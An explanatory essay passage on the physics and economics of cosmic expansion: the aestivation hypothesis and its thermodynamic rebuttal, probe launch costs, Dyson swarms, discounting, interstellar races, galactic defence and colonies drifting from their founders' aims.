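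After a joule has been used to erase bits, its energy still exists as heat. If the agent stores that heat in an insulated block, it can later use the temperature difference between the block and the sky. It loses the benefit of a colder future only if it lets the heat escape into the sky too soon. The original argument is wrong because it treats the joule as used up once the bits are erased.

### When waiting does pay

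Eventually the agent will have used up all the differences among its own possessions, and everything it owns will be at one temperature. It can then erase more bits only by letting this matter cool into the sky. Each time the matter cools by a small amount dT_R, it releases C dT_R of heat, where C is its heat capacity and T_R its temperature. An ideal engine turns a fraction 1 − T/T_R of this into work, where T is the temperature of the sky. Adding up the work until the matter is as cold as the sky, and dividing by the kT ln 2 needed for each bit, gives Bennett and colleagues' formula for the number of erasures,

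N = C/(k ln 2) × (R − 1 − ln R),

where R is the starting temperature of the matter divided by that of the sky.

For matter at 300 kelvin and a sky at 3 kelvin, R is 100 and the expression in brackets is about 94. If the agent waits about 120 billion years, until the sky cools to 0.003 kelvin, R is 100,000 and the expression is almost 100,000. For a block with the same heat capacity as before, waiting raises the number of erasures from 9.9 × 10²⁷ to 1.0 × 10³¹, a factor of about 1,060.

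An agent can't take the first amount now and collect the rest later. Once the matter has cooled to 3 kelvin, the agent could keep cooling it along with the sky and use each new temperature difference as it appeared, but small differences yield very little. If it acted each time the sky had cooled by 1%, it would act nearly 700 times on the way to 0.003 kelvin and add only about 0.03 to the 94. In this situation the impatient agent does lose nearly everything, as Sandberg and colleagues said.

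### A box of old light

Even then, Bennett and colleagues see a way for the agent to keep working. It could build a large insulated container, empty except for radiation at the sky's present temperature. The radiation would be a second reservoir, colder than the agent's matter, and the agent could run an engine between the two as it did with the blocks of stone. The heat would stay in the container, so the agent could still release it into a colder sky later. Once the matter and the radiation reached the same temperature, the agent could build another container.

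The boxes would have to be enormous, because cold radiation holds very little energy. Suppose a box absorbs the heat of one block at 300 kelvin, which might weigh little more than a kilogram. To warm from 3 to only 3.3 kelvin, the box would need to be about 2,700 kilometres across, nearly four fifths of the Moon's diameter. Larger boxes need less wall per cubic metre enclosed, so the method suits an agent working on an astronomical scale.

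Building the walls also takes matter, which is in limited supply. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilization has no reason to aestivate until it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought that matter to a single temperature. After that, it has to put entropy into the open sky, and it should wait for the sky to cool.

### What the rebuttal leaves open

The rebuttal depends on insulation that holds for hundreds of billions of years. A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post objected that some heat always leaks, so erasing bits at a high temperature does leave the agent with less to use later. That is true of any real box, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not studied the limits of insulation. But a store of hot fuel leaks too, so an agent that left its stores untouched would lose some of their negentropy without using it to compute.

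In the two-block example, an agent that starts early gains 4.7 × 10²⁵ erasures. If it then keeps the blocks at 250 kelvin until the sky cools to 0.003 kelvin, it can make about 370,000 times as many, so most of its computing would still happen late. But the rebuttal removes the reason to do nothing in the meantime, and the aestivation hypothesis depends on that reason to explain a quiet sky.

Friction is another reason not to sleep. Slower operations waste less negentropy, so Hanson infers that aliens might want to run slowly but should start as soon as they can. They would also need to stay active enough to notice an attack.

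Both sides treat the sky as a heat bath that can absorb any amount of heat. Krauss and Starkman had already calculated that an object will receive only a finite number of photons from the background radiation, however long it waits, so it will eventually lose thermal contact with that radiation. Sandberg and colleagues reply that radiation from the horizon maintains some thermal contact. Bennett and colleagues warn that both the original argument and their own could fail if the bath is finite.

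They also leave out the fixed size of atoms and the slower exchange of heat as photons become rarer. At the lowest temperatures, a photon mass far too small for anyone to have detected could prevent a machine from radiating. Experiments show only that any such mass is below 10⁻¹⁸ electronvolts, while the typical thermal energy at 10⁻³¹ kelvin is about 10⁻³⁵ electronvolts. Bennett and colleagues say it is unclear whether there would still be any reason to wait in a more realistic model of the universe.

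The final temperature is also uncertain, because the estimate assumes that the expansion's acceleration never changes. Sandberg and colleagues consider two alternatives. If the expansion sped up until it tore everything apart, an agent would have to use its energy before then, though probably still after a long wait. If the horizon gave off no radiation, they think the agent should wait until protons or black holes decayed, or until its own heat mattered as much as the sky's.

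Sandberg and colleagues have apparently not published a reply to the rebuttal, but Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarized the argument fairly. Wiblin and Harris (2018) presented the hypothesis in *Where are the aliens?*, an interview with Sandberg, and added a note in April 2019 that a new paper strongly disputed its physics.

### Gathering matter before it is lost

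A civilization that plans to use its matter later should not let it drift away. Sandberg and colleagues therefore predict that astronomers should find signs that something is suppressing the processes that permanently lose matter. For example, galaxies might lose less gas than expected, or clusters held together by gravity might be heavier than standard cosmology allows. About 2.5% of the matter that goes into stars ends up in black holes, which makes it useless for building. A civilization could reduce this loss by seeding gas clouds with dust so that they break up into smaller stars. We would then see fewer of the heavy blue-white stars that become black holes.

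They think a sleeping civilization could let ordinary stars burn, because a star loses only about 0.07% of its mass as light over its lifetime. This assumes the civilization can later turn the remaining mass into energy. If it could use only fusion, which releases less than 1% of the mass as energy, the lost light would be at least 7% of its energy supply.

In an online forum discussion of Sandberg and colleagues, readers objected that even the smaller loss is enormous in absolute terms. The hypothesis's own numbers support this objection. If a civilization stored a star's light until the sky reached 10⁻⁸ kelvin, that light could erase over 180,000 times as many bits as the star's entire mass could erase today. An agent that wanted the most computation would therefore surround the stars with collectors, unless the collectors used up more resources than they saved. One reader pointed out that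 if the loss of starlight is too small to matter, the sleepers have little reason to stop a neighbour from using it now.

Preventing galaxies from colliding would be even more conspicuous. Collisions throw gas, stars and dark matter into intergalactic space, but steering a galaxy out of the way would use up at least 3.5% of its mass. If this took a billion years, it would give off as much power as 500 trillion Suns. Astronomers have seen nothing like this. Sandberg and colleagues infer that any sleepers nearby either care only about their own galaxy or supercluster, or do not mind if parts of their territory lose contact with each other.

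An agent that wants distant matter has to collect it early, even if it plans to compute much later. Everything outside the Local Group will be out of reach in around 150 billion years, about a tenth of the way through a 1.4-trillion-year wait. An agent that waited before expanding could therefore collect only the matter in the Local Group. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that probes launched now at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 69,000 times the mass of a supercluster. If distant parts of the computation can run separately, the gain from this extra mass multiplies any gain from waiting, so an agent that wants as much computation as possible has reason to expand early and compute late.

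Bennett and colleagues' correction strengthens the case for early expansion. If a civilization can start computing at once without losing anything later, new matter is useful as soon as it arrives. They write that the cooling of the sky is an additional incentive to take control of as much of the universe as possible, including matter that is already at a single temperature and could do no work in a non-expanding universe. Even a cold, inert asteroid would be worth taking, because an agent could use it to build the walls of another box.

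## What would expansion cost, and what would it bring in?

An agent must reach distant matter to use it, which takes energy, time and some risk. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated the energy needed for the most ambitious form of expansion, in which a civilization around one star sends probes to every galaxy within range. Their main estimate is about six hours of the Sun's output. It assumes that engineers will learn to copy anything that happens in nature and that machines will be able to do any job without people. The first assumption makes a very small self-replicating probe plausible, because an acorn can already build an oak.

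### Taking Mercury apart

The launches need a star's power, so the plan begins with a Dyson swarm made from Mercury. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would provide 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for iron mirrors half a millimetre thick. A far thinner film on a frame of struts would be enough.

Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. They power machines that dig up rock and launch it into space, where factories turn it into collectors that beam energy back to the mine. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful energy, that a tenth of this goes into lifting rock, and that each load takes five years to become working collectors. On these figures, a square kilometre of collectors can lift enough rock in five years to make about 670 more. They calculate that the planet would be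 gone in 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four.

The exact figures matter little when growth is this fast. Even if each square kilometre made only 67 others in five years, the job would take about 50 years.

Heat is a bigger problem, and they mention it only in connection with the planet's core. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If a tenth as much energy ended up as heat on the surface during those four years, the surface would have to reach about 4,300 kelvin to radiate it away, which is hot enough to boil iron. At 1,000 kelvin, radiating the same heat would take over 1,300 years unless the builders added large radiators.

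But collectors made from just a thousandth of Mercury would power all the launches in about 250 days, and the heat from lifting that much rock could escape at 1,000 kelvin in about two years.

### Launching and stopping

A rocket that carried fuel for both speeding up and slowing down would be enormously heavy, so Armstrong and Sandberg propose a launcher that stays behind. One option is a coilgun, a long row of electromagnets that pull the probe forward in turn. They assume that half the energy ends up in the probe, but they do not say how long the gun would be. A probe accelerating at 10,000 times the Earth's gravity would need a barrel about 4 AU long to reach 80% of the speed of light. Lasers or particle beams, which they also suggest, would not need a barrel.

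Nobody is waiting at the other end to catch the probe, so it has to carry a rocket for braking. The launch mass m₀ depends on the payload m₁, the speed v that the rocket has to shed, and its effective exhaust speed u:

m₀ = m₁ × exp[artanh(v/c) ÷ (u/c)]

The function artanh(v/c) is close to v/c at low speeds but grows without limit as v approaches the speed of light. At 80% of light speed it is about 1.10. A fusion rocket's exhaust speed is about 8.4% of light speed, so the exponent is 13.0 and the probe has to weigh about 450,000 times as much as its payload. A 30-gram payload would need a probe of nearly 14 tonnes.

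The last two columns show how long a swarm that captured a third of the Sun's output would need to power all the launches.

| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Probe mass | Bright galaxies in reach | 30-gram payload | 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 940 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
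| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,400 years |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 750 years |

The probe masses are for the 30-gram payload. A probe without a rocket would rely on the expansion of space to slow it down, which could work only for the most distant galaxies.

The six-hour figure depends most on the payload. The 500-tonne alternative comes from a detailed design for a self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas published in 1980. With that payload, the time rises to 11,400 years, which is still short compared with the journey.

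The rocket's efficiency matters almost as much, because the rocket's launch mass depends on it exponentially. A fission rocket that got half as much energy from its fuel would have to be about 310 times heavier, and the launches would take six days instead of half an hour. Armstrong and Sandberg also assume that each rocket gradually consumes its own engine as fuel until only the payload is left. A uranium reactor can't do this, because a few grams of uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction. Keeping a one-kilogram engine to the end would make the probe 34 times heavier and extend the launches to 17 hours. An agent with a star's energy could easily power the launches in either case.

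The number of galaxies within reach depends on whether the probes stop to refuel. Ord points out that the expansion of space slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes. A fusion probe launched at 80% of light speed can travel at most 7.6 billion light years, measured in present-day distances. If it refuelled often enough to maintain its speed, it could approach 13.2 billion light years and reach about five times as many galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg prefer direct flights because more galaxies move out of reach during each stop, but Ord expects the stops to be short compared with the millions of years between them.

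### Dust on the way

At 99% of the speed of light, a grain of dust a hundredth of a millimetre wide hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that an unshielded probe could survive anything up to that. For one probe to arrive on average, the sender has to launch

R = exp(dAρ)

of them, where d is the distance, A the area the probe presents to the dust, and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the most distant galaxies R is about 31, which they round up to 40. At the lower speeds, two probes per galaxy are enough.

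They say the dust estimate and the rocket efficiency are the weakest parts of the design, and warn that with ten times as much dust it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group. Their own formula gives a less pessimistic result. With that much dust, the farthest galaxies would require about 700 trillion probes each, but 40 would still be enough to reach any galaxy within about 1.4 billion light years, a region that contains over 4 million bright galaxies.

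The size of the probe is a more serious problem. The calculation gives every probe with a 30-gram payload a cross-section of one square centimetre, but 35 tonnes of uranium with that cross-section would be 18 kilometres long. A compact block of the same mass would be about a metre and a half wide. On the way to the farthest galaxies in its range, the block would suffer hundreds of impacts as powerful as a grenade explosion, so it would need a shield rather than a spare probe. Armstrong and Sandberg mention shields but leave them out of the calculation. Dust is also much thicker inside the Milky Way, so they suggest the probes might have to start from a base around ten thousand light years outside it.

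### Swarms that grind themselves to dust

A Dyson swarm also has to avoid destroying itself. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated that if the collectors' orbits were random, each would collide with another after a time of roughly

t = P/(2πF),

where P is the orbital period and F the share of the star's light that the swarm blocks. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, this is two months. At Mercury's distance it is two weeks. Each collision creates fragments that smash other collectors, so the destruction accelerates, and in Lacki's model the swarm at the Earth's distance would be in pieces in little more than two days.

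A sensible builder would choose orbits that do not cross, but the gravity of planets and the pressure of sunlight would slowly shift them. Lacki estimates that Jupiter would wreck an abandoned swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun within a few hundred thousand years, and that most abandoned swarms would last no more than a few million.

This hardly affects the launches, which take hours or months. A swarm made from a thousandth of Mercury would be safer still, because it would block so little light that each collector would go about 38 years between collisions, even on random orbits.

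The problem matters more to an agent that wants to live on starlight for billions of years. It could correct the swarm's orbits by reflecting sunlight, which Lacki thinks may be enough in a system like ours. It could also remove the planets that disturb them. Dismantling a planet like the Earth would take a few days of the Sun's energy output, and ejecting Jupiter would take decades. Either way, the agent would need repair machines that lasted as long as the swarm.

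### Expansion as an investment

Expansion would use very little energy compared with what it would bring in, but the wait for that energy would be long. Launching two fusion probes takes 1.8 × 10²¹ joules, and the stars of the Milky Way give off that much in far less than a trillionth of a second.

Economists compare costs and benefits at different times with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of delay. At a rate r, an income of Y per year that begins in T years is worth

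(Y/r) × e^(−rT)

today. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so a probe travelling at 80% of light speed would take just over 3 million years to get there. If energy is the only measure of value, Andromeda repays the launch only when the discount rate is below about 0.002% a year. At 1% a year, it is worth sending a probe to a star like the Sun only if the star is within about 2,800 light years. That would still give the agent millions of stars, but no other galaxies.

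How far an agent would expand therefore depends much more on its patience than on the price of a launch. Sandberg and colleagues expect advanced civilizations to be patient. People often discount the future because they may not live to see it, and a mature civilization would be less likely to die out. It could also switch itself off during a long wait so that it didn't experience the delay. Only patient civilizations would undertake projects that last millions of years, so we should expect civilizations operating at that scale to be patient.

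The last argument is about which civilizations an astronomer would notice, not whether a particular agent would be patient. The first two fail if impatience is part of the agent's goal. A system built to produce as much as possible this century would not start to value the next one just because it was safe. Pausing would not help it either, because the century would pass during the pause.

The risk of losing probes matters less, because spares take so few resources to build. A colony that arrives safely and then pursues other goals is harder to guard against. Ord warns that a civilization's values could drift so far that its original aims fail even though its settlements flourish. A sender that fears this might keep its colonies close, though fear of rivals could lead it to settle farther away.

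### Resources that can never report back

An agent could reach many galaxies from which it could never send anything home. A light signal sent today can reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away, but a reply can return only from within half that distance. Ord estimates that this smaller region contains around 2 billion of the 20 billion galaxies we can still affect, including faint ones. Probes travel slower than light, so they could send something back from fewer galaxies than that.

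The rest are useless to an agent that wants the answer to a question, but they are still worth having for one that wants as many happy minds as possible, as long as the colonies do what they were sent to do.

Even the galaxies that can reply might contribute little. Ord points out that they would have to send their results before the expansion of space cut them off, while the sky was still relatively warm. Most would have to do so within about 20 billion years, when the sky will be at around 1 kelvin. A joule can erase about 100 million times as many bits at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, the temperature that Sandberg and colleagues consider realistic, as it can at 1 kelvin. A single cluster of 1,000 galaxies that saved its energy until the sky was that cold could erase around 40 times as many bits as all 2 billion galaxies could in the time available to them. This applies to computing that has to release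 its waste heat into the open sky.

### Bringing the matter home

An agent that wanted the matter itself could try to move it before it was cut off. Sandberg and colleagues imagine turning part of each distant galaxy into light and using this as rocket exhaust to push the rest towards home. Light is the fastest possible exhaust, so u = c and the rocket equation gives the surviving fraction as

m₁/m₀ = exp[−artanh(v/c)].

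The matter must travel at least as fast as the expansion of space carries it away. At a distance r, that speed is H₀r, where H₀ is the present expansion rate. But the agent first has to get there, and in the meantime the distance grows. If its probes travel at almost the speed of light, the speed required becomes roughly

v = H₀r × e^(H₀r/c).

Matter now 2.9 billion light years away would have to travel at 24% of the speed of light, and 78% of its mass would arrive. From 5.8 billion light years away, half would arrive. From 8.2 billion light years away, the matter would have to travel at the speed of light, so none of it would arrive.

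Sandberg and colleagues add up the contributions from every distance and get 2,705 times the mass of the home supercluster. They say 7.7% of the reachable mass remains, but that percentage includes matter well beyond 8.2 billion light years. About 42% of the matter within that distance would arrive.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes the agent can turn any kind of matter entirely into light, and it ignores the fuel needed to stop on arrival. Most matter is dark matter or thin gas, and nobody knows how to convert either entirely into light. Without them, the yield falls to around 27 superclusters, and some of this would be lost escaping the gravity of the clusters where it started. An agent that needed everything in one place would still end up with far more than it could find at home.

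### What does a delay cost?

Every year of waiting wastes starlight and puts a few more galaxies out of reach. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) expressed the loss in human lives. The Virgo Supercluster has about 10¹³ stars. If the energy of each star could power 10⁴² operations per second and a human mind needs 10¹⁷ operations per second, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at once. If each mind lived for a century, a one-second delay would lose about 10²⁹ lives. If people had to remain biological, with ten billion around each star, the same delay would still lose more than 10¹³ lives.

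Bostrom concludes from these figures that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would waste less than 1% of what they could provide. Waiting that long would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of losing everything by just one percentage point.

Ord reaches a similar result by counting the galaxies that remain within reach. The reachable region loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, or around three galaxies. A delay of 1 million years would put 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, and a delay of 100 million years would put 2% out of reach. The loss becomes serious only after about a billion years, when it reaches a fifth of the galaxies. By this measure, a delay of 50 million years would be worth accepting for one percentage point of safety, five times as long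 as in Bostrom's estimate. The starlight wasted during the delay is a small loss if the agent can later get energy from the rest of a star's mass.

A patient agent with no competitors would therefore have little reason to hurry into space. It could spend a thousand years testing its probes and lose only one galaxy in 5 million. An impatient agent would lose more by waiting, but it would care mainly about nearby stars, which would remain within reach.

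### When would an economy outgrow the Sun?

People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, while the Sun produces 3.8 × 10²⁶. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculated how long it would take to close the gap. If energy use grows continuously at a rate r, the time is

t = ln(3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2 × 10¹³) ÷ r = 30.6/r.

That comes to 1,020 years at 3% a year and 204 years at 15%. If growth compounds once a year, the 15% figure rises to about 220 years.

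The 3% rate is close to the recent growth of the world's electricity use, and 15% is their figure for AI over the past five years. Applying 15% to all energy use is hard to justify, because they say AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. They expect AI to match all other electricity use by around 2050, though at their growth rates this would happen closer to 2060. But the starting point makes little difference. If only AI's electricity use kept growing at 15%, from about 5 × 10¹⁰ watts, it would still equal the Sun's output in around 240 years.

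| Limit | At 3% a year | At 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 300 years | 60 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 1,020 years | 204 years |
| Growth would require travel faster than light | 1,340 years | 240 years |
| Radius of the settled region at that point | 100 light years | 20 light years |

This calculation assumes a steady growth rate, and no growth rate has ever stayed steady for a thousand years. Nachtrieb and Smith list high energy prices and more efficient hardware among the factors that could slow AI down. Waste heat on the Earth would also become a problem long before the Sun's energy ran short.

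The last two rows of the table follow from geometry. The number of stars within a given distance grows roughly with the cube of that distance. Because settlers can't travel faster than light, the region they have settled after t years has a volume of at most (4/3)π(ct)³. A region expanding at that limit grows at a rate of 3/t, which is 0.3% a year after 1,000 years and 0.03% after 10,000. Growth slows further once the region is wider than the Milky Way's disc is thick, because most of the new stars are then around the region's edge. Exponential growth at any constant rate therefore eventually exceeds what expansion can supply, even at the speed of light.

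The cubic limit can be used to argue for either staying home or leaving. An economy that doubles every few decades would get almost nothing from the stars in time to sustain that growth, so better machines are a better investment. Cannell expected AIs to improve their chips before building starships for this reason. But a growing economy also uses up its own star within centuries, and after that it can get more energy only from other stars.

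The two arguments assume different goals. An agent that wants a constant rate of growth will fail whether it leaves or stays, but one that wants the largest possible total can accept slower growth. The stars in a sphere 100 light years in radius have a combined output of about 16,000 times the Sun's, which would be well worth having for the second agent even if it took a million years to collect.

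### Data centres in orbit

Computers in Earth orbit may be the first small step in this direction. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission to launch a constellation of AI data centres, and gave progress towards using the Sun's full output as a main reason. Lonestar Data Holdings, a smaller company, also plans to put data centres in space. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that competes with SpaceX, which may help explain the paper's enthusiasm for space.

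Data centres in orbit are attractive because they would get nearly constant sunlight and wouldn't have to compete for land, water or connections to the power grid. Nachtrieb and Smith also mention free cooling, which is misleading, because a satellite has to radiate all its heat. A 100-megawatt data centre in orbit would need about 245,000 square metres of solar panels at 30% efficiency. It would also need about 110,000 square metres of radiators at 300 kelvin, even if they radiated from both sides and absorbed no sunlight.

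Whether computing in orbit pays depends mostly on the price of a launch. Suppose electricity on the ground costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and the computers last five years. Each kilowatt of power in orbit then saves about $2,200 in electricity. If the panels, radiators and frame weigh 10 kilograms per kilowatt, launching them has to cost less than about $220 per kilogram to break even, because building them costs money too. Commercial launches have usually cost thousands of dollars per kilogram.

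Armstrong and Sandberg's plan avoids most of this expense because its machines make the collectors from material already in space. An orbital data centre built on Earth is little guide to how much that would cost, but it does test whether growing demand for computing can lead someone to pay to put computers in space.

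## Would rivals, or the fear of losing control, decide the matter?

An agent without rivals could delay expanding for a million years and lose very little, but rivals could take the galaxy in that time. An agent might therefore expand to keep ahead of them, but its distant colonies might stop obeying it and become new rivals.

### One expander is enough

Suppose that a thousand civilizations arise in the Milky Way and 999 of them never leave home. The other sends out probes that travel at 1% of the speed of light and build more probes wherever they land. Ivliev calculates that the probes could cross the galaxy's disc, which is about 100,000 light years wide, in about ten million years. Each hop of 10 light years takes 1,000 years, so if the probes spend another 1,000 years building successors at each stop, the crossing still takes only 20 million years. By then that civilization controls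 over 100 billion stars, and each of the others has one.

This is a selection effect, in which an expander ends up with nearly every star even though nearly every civilization stays home. It requires only that a few agents want distant resources, for whatever reason, and that nobody stops them. Because it doesn't depend on a general urge to spread, it avoids Ćirković's objection that machines would lack the biological drives behind human expansion.

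Selection is a serious objection to the claim that all advanced minds withdraw into dense matter or sleep at home. If each of the thousand civilizations independently had a 99% chance of staying home, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 23,000. Selection is a much weaker objection to the same forecast about a single superintelligence, which might well be one of those that stay.

Defenders can reply that civilizations' choices are not independent. If some law pushes every civilization the same way, as Smart believes, a thousand of them are no more likely to include an exception than ten. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, quotes a similar reply from the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman. They argued that aggressive civilizations soon destroy themselves with weapons, so any society that survives long enough to colonize the galaxy is among the least likely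 to build an empire. This may rule out conquerors, but a peaceful society could still collect sunlight around stars where nobody lives.

Another reply is that somebody enforces a ban, as the sleeping civilizations of the aestivation hypothesis would. But a ban works only where the enforcer has machines that can find and stop the probes, so anyone enforcing a ban across the galaxy must already have expanded across it.

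The best reply for an AI built on Earth is that it might be a singleton, whereas selection needs a population whose members differ and compete. Hanson (2008) argues that our descendants' behaviour depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, because in nature coordination is only local and competition decides the rest. A system that had settled every conflict on Earth could stay there without a rival from Earth taking the stars instead. Selection would matter again only if the system met aliens or founded colonies that came to differ from it.

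### A wildfire at the frontier

Hanson's 1998 paper works out how colonists would behave once selection had acted on them for a long time. In the model, seeds land at "oases" such as stars, grow there and launch more seeds towards oases farther out. Colonists have varied preferences, each colony chooses for itself, and whoever reaches an empty oasis first gets it. The average number of seeds that one colony delivers to the next region is

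G = R/(C × A),

where R is the stock of resources the colony has built up after paying for its launcher, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the flight.

At the very front, G settles at 1. If it were 2, colonists could leave a little earlier or fly a little farther and still replace themselves, and those who did would pull ahead of the rest. This continues until colonists who went any faster would fail to replace themselves. At that point, a colony that launches a thousand seeds loses 999 on average.

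Tougher seeds become extremely valuable. If the danger is the same all along the route, halving the rate at which seeds are lost replaces A with its square root. If only one ordinary seed in a trillion would survive the trip, launching a million of the tougher seeds would get as many through, on average, as launching a trillion ordinary ones.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire, which burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. So the fastest expanders don't necessarily do the most computing. A slower agent that came after them could use the starlight and heavy matter they didn't have time to exploit, unless they had left someone behind to guard it. Hanson acknowledges that the model doesn't treat slower waves of expansion carefully.

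Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, doubts that large-scale settlement would waste much at all. Hanson's colonists make short hops over many generations, which gives selection time to work, whereas probes that fly directly to distant galaxies have few generations. There is also less and less to gain from burning more fuel. If an agent makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest entirely into energy to launch them, their speed is

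v = c√(1 − f²).

If the agent makes half the mass into probes, they can travel at 87% of the speed of light. Making only a tenth of it into probes raises their speed to 99.5%, so the agent gives up four fifths of its probes to go 15% faster.

A small advantage in speed also matters less between rivals who start far apart. Suppose two civilizations begin expanding at the same moment, 100 million light years apart, and one is 1% slower. If we ignore the expansion of space, the slower one still arrives first throughout a region about 10 billion light years across, so it could use some of its resources for things other than speed. If both had started from the same planet, the faster one would have arrived first everywhere.

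### Getting there first

In Sandberg's analysis, if two groups race from the same starting point, the one with more resources wins because it can send a faster probe to every target its rival chooses. The weaker group could concentrate on a few targets, but the stronger one can do the same if it sees this. The weaker group therefore has a reason to launch early and in secret.

Otherwise, a race need not begin with a hasty launch. A delay of d years is worthwhile if it raises the speed from v₁ to v₂ and

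L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d,

where L is the distance. Going at 51% of light speed instead of 50% saves four years on a journey of 100 light years and 39 million years on a journey of a billion. Hanson similarly finds that colonists should not leave home in earnest until growth there has begun to slow.

A group can also reach a distant destination sooner by taking nearby resources first. In Sandberg's example, one group has 80% of a solar system's resources and sends probes at 83% of light speed, reaching a destination 200 light years away in 240 years. The weaker group's probes could travel at only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years. But if it first spends between about 7 and 40 years collecting matter from nearby stars, it can overtake the stronger group and arrive in as little as 214 years. This assumes that it can use the new matter almost at once. Sandberg mentions an earlier estimate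 that this step would take about 40 years, which would leave too little time to overtake the stronger group in this example, though the strategy would still work over longer distances.

The race might be over before anyone leaves the solar system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of Russia, which increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons, and remains powerful largely because of that land. A country or company that reached the asteroids first could likewise turn a temporary lead in technology into a lasting lead in resources without fighting anybody, while latecomers would still have to escape Earth's gravity.

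It is unclear whether control of the long-term future would be settled on Earth, in a contest for the Sun's energy, or in a race to the stars. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for dismantling Mercury, the number of solar collectors around the Sun would roughly triple each year, so a builder with a year's lead would have about three times as much power as its rival until the material ran out. The leader could also build closer to the Sun and shade its rival's collectors.

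But machines that can dismantle a planet could also multiply factories on the ground, so one side might already have won on Earth. Two rivals that both had such machines would probably not let each other start a year early. A race to the stars between equals seems the least likely of the three, because whoever controls the Sun's output could expand faster than everyone else.

Current law does little to prevent this. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) notes that the Outer Space Treaty limits states' territorial expansion but lets them extend their jurisdiction through private organizations they oversee and property they own. It says new space treaties are unlikely to succeed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements made early enough could still help, because other countries would be more likely to stop a grab while they still could if it were clearly illegal.

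### Could anyone take it away again?

Arriving first matters much less if a stronger rival can seize the territory later. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) considered a war between two civilizations, one controlling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. The attacker could combine the output of many stars into a laser beam of 10³⁵ watts, focused on a spot a few hundred kilometres wide. The beam would tear the Earth apart in a millisecond or two (Millidge gives 10 microseconds), and its target would have no warning before it hit.

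However, the attacker would have to aim using the target's position five million years before the beam arrived. That would be enough to hit a star, because stars move predictably, but a habitat that changes course at random could be almost anywhere by then.

Missiles can correct their aim as they approach, but they are slower than light, so the defender may see them coming. The defender can also deflect them instead of destroying them. A year before impact, a push that adds one metre per second of sideways speed makes a missile miss by over 30,000 kilometres, unless it has enough fuel to steer back. Invasion ships are even worse for the attacker, because they have to brake, and their exhaust would reveal them for thousands of years.

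The table shows how these advantages depend on distance. The third column assumes that the target changed its speed by one metre per second just after the attacker saw it.

| Distance | Age of the attacker's information when the beam arrives | How far the target is from its predicted position | Longest warning of a missile at 90% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AU | 17 minutes | 1 km | 55 seconds |
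| 4 light years | 8 years | 250,000 km | 5 months |
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 1,050 AU | 280,000 years |

Defence is therefore very strong between galaxies and much weaker within a solar system, where a rival would have the best chance of striking first. Millidge concludes that a war between prepared galactic civilizations would use up more resources than the attacker could gain. The main exceptions are when the attacker values destroying its enemy for its own sake, or when the target is a young civilization that still depends on a few fixed places. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours infers from this that whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it, so a land grab lasting a few million years could decide who controls most of the universe.

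MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect defenders to have the advantage, partly because a cloud of dust around a star would destroy anything that arrived at nearly the speed of light. They say they know of no standard analysis of the question. Millidge warns that the estimates come from someone who is not a physicist.

Sandberg gives a different reason for assuming that taking claimed resources is never worthwhile. A defender that can turn matter into energy could destroy its own supplies before the invader got them, so the invader would use up resources in the attack and gain none. This would deter an agent that wanted the resources for itself, but not one that mainly wanted to stop a rival from using them.

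Security would also make computing less efficient. The swarms and large cold spheres that get the most computation out of a star must stay around it, where an enemy can predict their position. Millidge's cautious defender removes the hydrogen from its stars and spreads it among billions of moving habitats, each with its own fuel. A single dense mind would be easier to hide than a swarm, but one hit could destroy it. An agent that feared attack would therefore have a reason to spread out even if it could do all its work in one place.

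### Colonies that stop obeying

The same defensive advantage would protect a disobedient colony from the agent that founded it. Sandberg told Wiblin and Harris that light can now travel between any two humans within a seventh of a second, but that our descendants will eventually be too far apart to coordinate. An agent in the Milky Way that sent an order to Andromeda would wait five million years to learn whether anyone had followed it.

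Phil Torres argued in Nautilus, drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations theory, that colonizing the universe could make human annihilation more likely, even if there are no aliens. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this account of conflict "largely flawed" and warns that such scepticism could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. If Millidge is right, colonies in different galaxies would have little to gain from attacking each other. This is less clear for colonies around neighbouring stars, because attacks over a few light years take less effort and give less warning.

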